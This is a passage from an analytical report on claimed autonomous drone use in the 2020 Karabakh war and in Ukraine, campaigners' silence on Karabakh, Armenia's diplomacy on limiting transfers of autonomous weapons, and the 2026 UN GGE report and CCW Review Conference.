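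A further claim followed in August 2026. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relays a New York Times report on what experts believe were the first deaths that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that on 6 July a small winged drone tried to reach a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia but crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined this wreck and those from several other attacks believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

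This is better evidence than a businessman's recollection because investigators have a wreck to examine, although they belong to one side in the war. It is also a poor candidate for the first case of a machine deciding to kill a person, because on this account the software selected a petrol station, but the weapon missed it and killed people the software had not selected.

In both Ukrainian cases, someone with direct knowledge of the drones says that software chose the target, but nobody with similar knowledge of Azerbaijan's munitions appears to have said the same about them. The newer Ukrainian claims have already become the standard example. Semafor's *UN secretary general seeks ban on AI weapons*, which covered António Guterres's July 2026 call for a ban, cited the reported Ukrainian test to show that such weapons were already in use.

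### Why campaigners rarely mentioned Karabakh

Campaigners for a treaty seldom mentioned the 2020 war. On 2 November 2020, during the fighting, Wareham (2020), then coordinator of Stop Killer Robots, issued a statement on the need for new law. She objected to weapons that use sensors to identify people and apply force to them, and she regretted the postponement of the UN talks, but she did not mention Karabakh. She described weapons development as "getting closer to machines making decisions over whom to kill", which places such machines in the future.

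The war is also missing from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2020), which covers events up to March 2021. The report does describe an open letter against autonomous weapons for which the Dutch peace organisation PAX gathered 170 scientists in December 2020, a month after the truce.

Two editorials from summer 2021 in the *CCW Report*, a civil-society newsletter on the UN talks, also do not mention the war. Acheson (2021), in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence*, complains that the talks seem to take place "in a vacuum", cut off from how weapons are developed and used. Acheson discusses vaccines, heatwaves and police brutality, but does not name Karabakh or Libya. In Acheson's account of the June consultations, Article 36 compared autonomous weapons that target people to anti-personnel mines and urged states to draw a line "before anyone gets hurt".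 Moyes (2021), in *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems*, sets out the campaign's demands for prohibitions and regulations without naming any war.

The campaign responded directly to other conflicts. After the UN report on Libya, Conboy wrote for the campaign that technology for targeting people without meaningful human control "is here now". In autumn 2022, Connolly's *Loitering munitions with autonomous capabilities used in Ukraine* condemned Russia's attacks on Kyiv and elsewhere with the Iranian-made Shahed-136 and called for negotiations on a treaty.

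The UN calendar only partly explains the silence on Karabakh. The GGE did not meet during the war, but the General Assembly's disarmament committee met from 6 October to 6 November, while the fighting continued, and 37 states mentioned killer robots there. The campaign also had an audience on 29 October, when it briefed more than 90 people online, including delegates from Turkey, which had supplied the TB2. The campaign changed coordinators in March 2021, which may have disrupted its work that spring but can't explain Wareham's statement the previous November.

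Campaigners may have been cautious because the facts were uncertain. If they had called the Harop a killer robot, its maker could have replied that a human operator was involved. But the campaign spoke out about the Shahed despite similar doubts. Connolly says the Shahed flies autonomously, but doesn't say that it chooses its own targets. If autonomous flight was enough to justify a statement in 2022, it would also have justified one about the Harop in 2020.

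Civilian harm may explain the difference better. The Shahed attacks hit a residential building in Kyiv and caused many civilian casualties, according to Connolly. In Karabakh, the best-documented harm to civilians came from other weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Azerbaijan*, based on an investigation in Stepanakert, the regional capital, describes apparently indiscriminate attacks with cluster munitions and artillery rockets, including strikes on homes on 4 October. Human Rights Watch was coordinating Stop Killer Robots at the time and following the war closely, but the unlawful attacks it found there involved much older kinds of weapon.

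The campaign's own message may also have mattered. Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 by calling for a preemptive ban, which makes sense only if the weapons are not yet in use. Wareham told TIME in 2018, for its article on the bus strike, that campaigners constantly debated when to drop the word "preemptive". Dropping it over Karabakh would have been risky, because campaigners would first have had to argue that the weapons used there were autonomous. The UN panel on Libya used the word "autonomous" in its report, so Conboy could quote it.

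Campaigners did eventually take a closer look at the war, when Article 36 collaborated on Bode and Watts's report.

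## How did diplomats bring the war into talks on autonomous weapons?

Armenia did the most to bring the war into diplomacy on autonomous weapons, but it did so late and mostly outside the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2020 and 2021 its diplomats complained of attacks on civilians but did not accuse Azerbaijan of letting machines choose targets. By 2025 they were describing the drones used against Armenians as autonomous weapons systems and asking for limits on the export of such systems. The GGE finished its report in September 2026 without those limits, and a conference in November extended the talks by two years.

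### A resolution three years before the war

Armenian politicians had already linked Israeli drones to autonomous weapons in 2017. That August, Israeli newspapers reported a complaint to Israel's defence ministry about Aeronautics, which makes the Orbiter 1K munition. According to the complaint, Azerbaijan had asked a visiting company team to demonstrate the munition on an Armenian position, the two operators refused, and more senior staff carried out the attack but missed. Aeronautics denied ever attacking live targets. The ministry suspended the company's permit to export the Orbiter 1K to the customer concerned.

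The Armenian delegation then proposed an urgent resolution on "lethal autonomous weapons" in the Euronest Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of the European Parliament and legislators from the EU's eastern neighbours. The assembly adopted it in Kyiv that autumn. According to Armenpress' *Armenia’s urgent resolution on “lethal autonomous weapons” adopted at Euronest PA*, the assembly condemned the targeted use of such weapons against civilians in conflict zones. It also called for investigation mechanisms there and urged the eastern countries to be transparent about their policies on "killer robots". Armen Ashotyan, who led the Armenian delegation, said the resolution was mainly about advanced drones, and he mentioned the suspended Israeli licence. Azerbaijan's delegation voted against the resolution.

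The alleged demonstration was a poor example of either of the assembly's concerns. If the complaint was accurate, people were deciding whether to strike, since two refused to attack and others took the controls. The target was also a military position. The suspension was more relevant to later events because it showed that an exporting government could cut off the supply of a weapon.

### What Armenia complained of in 2020 and 2021

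Armenia's diplomats did not use this language again when the war came. In a five-page letter to the UN Secretary-General dated 29 December, Armenia (2020) accused Azerbaijan of deliberately attacking civilians, torturing prisoners, and using cluster munitions and incendiary weapons. It also accused Turkey of supplying commanders, equipment and foreign fighters. Drones appear only in a footnote, in the title of a news report about a new Azerbaijani model called "Iti qovan", roughly "dog chaser". Armenia cited the name as an example of derogatory language.

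Armenia's UN ambassador, Mher Margaryan, mentioned drones at a Security Council meeting on landmines in April 2021. Panorama.am's *Armenian diplomat calls attention to Azerbaijan’s use of banned weapons* reports that he listed "various types of UAVs" among the weapons used in attacks on civilians, along with artillery, rockets, missiles, aircraft and cluster munitions. He criticized Azerbaijan for attacking civilians but did not ask who or what had picked the targets.

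Armenia probably had a stronger case against deliberate attacks on civilians than against autonomous weapons. Such attacks are illegal whatever the weapon, whereas no treaty prohibited autonomous weapons. Armenia would also have had to show that the weapons had chosen their own targets, and it had no public evidence of that.

### Armenia's "autonomous weapons systems"

Armenia (2025) drew the clearest link between the war and autonomous weapons in February 2025, at a meeting of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body. It said that it had suffered from "autonomous weapons systems" on a scale never seen before, and it counted drones and loitering munitions among them. It also said that these weapons had struck civilian infrastructure and cultural sites as well as military installations. Armenia did not name Azerbaijan or Karabakh, but it was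 almost certainly referring to them.

The accusation had changed since 2020. The December 2020 letter also describes damage to cultural sites, but it attributes the damage at Tigranakert to shelling and does not name the weapon that hit the cathedral in Shushi. In the OSCE statement, Armenia also blamed "remote-controlled and high-precision weapons" for civilian losses in recent conflicts, a description inconsistent with the "autonomous" label.

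The label also does not fit the definition the GGE was working with. Its *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft that the chair revised after each round of talks, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The Bayraktar TB2 does not meet this definition because a person fires its weapons. Only some loitering munitions meet it.

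Eight months later, Armenia used a definition close to the GGE's. Kotanjyan (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in *Statement by Mr. Arsen Kotanjyan* that LAWS differ from traditional arms because they can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's direct intervention. By that definition, many of the drones Armenia had called autonomous in February were traditional arms.

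### Why Armenia wants limits on transfers

Kotanjyan, a diplomat at Armenia's UN mission, said that Armenia fully supports the two-tier approach, which would prohibit LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate and cannot be used lawfully, and add measures to keep the use of other LAWS within the law. But he mainly emphasised transfers, an issue he said the GGE had not yet fully addressed. He argued that until rules are agreed, states should exercise "utmost due diligence" before authorising exports of LAWS.

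Armenia has proposed at least two tests for exporters. At the OSCE, it said states must not transfer autonomous weapons if there is a reasonable concern that someone will use them to commit grave breaches of the laws of war or serious human rights violations. In a submission on military AI for a report by the UN Secretary-General, Armenia asked exporters to look at the buyer's record and refuse a sale if there are credible concerns about the buyer's respect for international law. The second test is easier to apply because an exporter can examine past conduct but has to guess at future use.

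Armenia has reason to want rules on transfers because Azerbaijan fought the 2020 war with Israeli loitering munitions and Turkish armed drones. A rule on how a weapon is used works only if the user accepts and obeys it, and Armenia has little reason to trust that Azerbaijan would. A rule on transfers applies to the seller, before the weapon reaches the battlefield. The Arms Trade Treaty already required exporters to assess the risk of serious violations in 2020, but Israel and Turkey had signed it without ratifying it.

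Export controls had some effect during the war. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports to Turkey of the camera turrets fitted to the TB2, without having to decide whether the drone was autonomous. It cancelled the permits the following April, after concluding that Azerbaijan had used this equipment in Karabakh.

Armenia's proposed limits would not cover the TB2, and might not cover the Harop, if they applied only to lethal autonomous weapons. They would also do little about drones that Azerbaijan builds itself, such as the Iti qovan. Armenia therefore has an incentive to use "autonomous" broadly, which may explain its OSCE statement, but a general rule on arms exports would meet its needs better. The proposed test based on a buyer's record could also count against Armenia. Human Rights Watch found in 2020 that Armenian forces had either fired or supplied the cluster munitions that hit the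 Azerbaijani city of Barda.

In February 2026 Armenia's foreign minister moved towards the more general argument. Mirzoyan (2026), in *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs of Armenia Ararat Mirzoyan*, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that states must not supply conventional weapons of any kind, which would include the TB2, where there is a risk of violations. He was milder on LAWS than Kotanjyan had been. He asked for "appropriate regulatory measures, including restrictions" where such weapons cannot reliably comply with the law, but did not mention prohibition. He also did not mention the war. He had good reason not to revive old accusations, because Armenia and Azerbaijan had signed a joint declaration in Washington in August 2025 and he was speaking of a new chapter of peace.

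### The war was nearly absent from the GGE

States seem to have mentioned Karabakh rarely, if at all, in the GGE. The group met for 20 days in 2021, more than in any earlier year. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) lists no speakers from Armenia or Azerbaijan for the first days of the August session or for the September and December sessions. Israel appears often, and Turkey several times. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* describes long arguments that year over definitions and how international law applies, but does not mention the war.

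Armenia spoke in the GGE on 3 September 2026 but did not mention Karabakh, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It welcomed the draft report's passages on human judgement and accountability. It regretted that the draft left out the risks of transfer and of diversion, in which weapons end up with someone other than the approved buyer.

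Membership probably explains part of this. Neither Armenia nor Azerbaijan was a party to the CCW at the time of the war. States outside the convention can attend the GGE and speak as observers, so Armenia's 2026 statement does not show that it has since joined. Observers cannot block a decision, and a new protocol would not bind them unless they joined. Israel and Turkey, which supplied Azerbaijan's best-known drones, are parties, and each can veto a text because the GGE works by consensus.

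### Israel, Turkey and Azerbaijan

According to Bruun, Israel, India and Russia were among a small group of states that in 2021 wanted the talks to stay limited to "lethal" systems. Most other states wanted to drop the word because non-lethal autonomous weapons can also break the law. Israel also joined Canada and the United States in opposing "human control" as the agreed term for what the law requires. The Harop's makers advertise human control, so Israel was not necessarily trying to protect its exports.

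Turkey explained its position on 4 September 2026, shortly before the GGE adopted its report. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, it was willing to join the consensus but said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. It did not want references to control and human judgement to require constant human control during every phase of a weapon's use. It also said nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and industry, or require states to share source code. Turkey makes and exports drones, including the Kargu-2, so it has a commercial as well as a military interest in these points.

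Azerbaijan's position is harder to determine. It opposed the Euronest resolution, but that vote was partly a response to an Armenian accusation. The Non-Aligned Movement, which Azerbaijan chaired from 2019 until early 2024, has called for a binding instrument on LAWS, but about 120 countries share that position, so it is weak evidence of what Azerbaijan itself wants.

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on LAWS in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Israel and Turkey among the 11 states that abstained. Both abstained again on a second resolution in 2024, which Armenia supported. Azerbaijan neither opposed nor abstained on either resolution, so each time it voted in favour or did not vote. A third resolution, in 2025, urged CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation". According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states supported it in committee.

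In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper to the CCW on behalf of 44 states that were ready to begin negotiations based on the rolling text. None of the four countries discussed here was on the list. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using the text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

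### Would the GGE's report cover the Harop?

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The most important part of the report for weapons like the Harop is paragraph 25, which describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft paragraph essential and urged states not to narrow it.

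Before the group adopted the paragraph, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. He also said that people planning an attack have chosen a specific group of targets if they have identified a particular formation. But if they have chosen only a category of targets and the weapon decides which objects within it to strike, he said, that does not exclude the weapon from the definition.

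On this reading, the answer depends on the weapon's equipment and software:

| Weapon | What it can do without an operator | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Fly, but not choose and fire at targets | No |
| Harpy | Choose radars that match its programming and attack them | Yes |
| Harop with cameras only | Track and strike a target that an operator has marked | Probably not |
| Harop with a radar seeker as well | Choose and attack radars, if it has kept the Harpy's mode | Probably yes |

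If weapons are classified by what they can do, a Harop with a working radar-hunting mode would count as a lethal autonomous weapon system even if operators had picked all its targets in 2020. The dispute over how Azerbaijan used its weapons then matters less for classifying them, but it still matters for judging whether their use was lawful and under adequate human control.

The test also makes hidden capabilities more important. The definition could cover all three of Azerbaijan's Israeli munitions if they can strike without human assessment, as Bode and Watts suspect on thin evidence. An outsider would probably need to examine the software to find out, and Turkey has said that the report must not require anyone to hand it over.

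States may also still disagree about the paragraph. The chair called it a "working characterization", and Turkey emphasised that it does not prejudge future understandings. A month later, EJIL: Talk! published a legal analysis titled *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (2026).

Armenia got some of what it wanted. Switzerland said the draft of 3 September seemed to keep the logic of the two-tier approach, and the agreed elements include human control, responsibility and accountability. But the chair's summary of the adopted report, given the following week and transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not include transfers. The chair had also removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. Some states had objected to the word "shall" in it because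 it sounded like treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations.

Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also said that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

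### The November 2026 Review Conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. Seven countries, led by Austria, Brazil and others that had long favoured a treaty, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.

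Neither the report nor the November decision restricts sales of the Harop, whether or not the weapon counts as autonomous. States could still add a rule on transfers by 2028, but it would prevent sales like those that armed Azerbaijan only if it were binding and Israel and Turkey accepted it.
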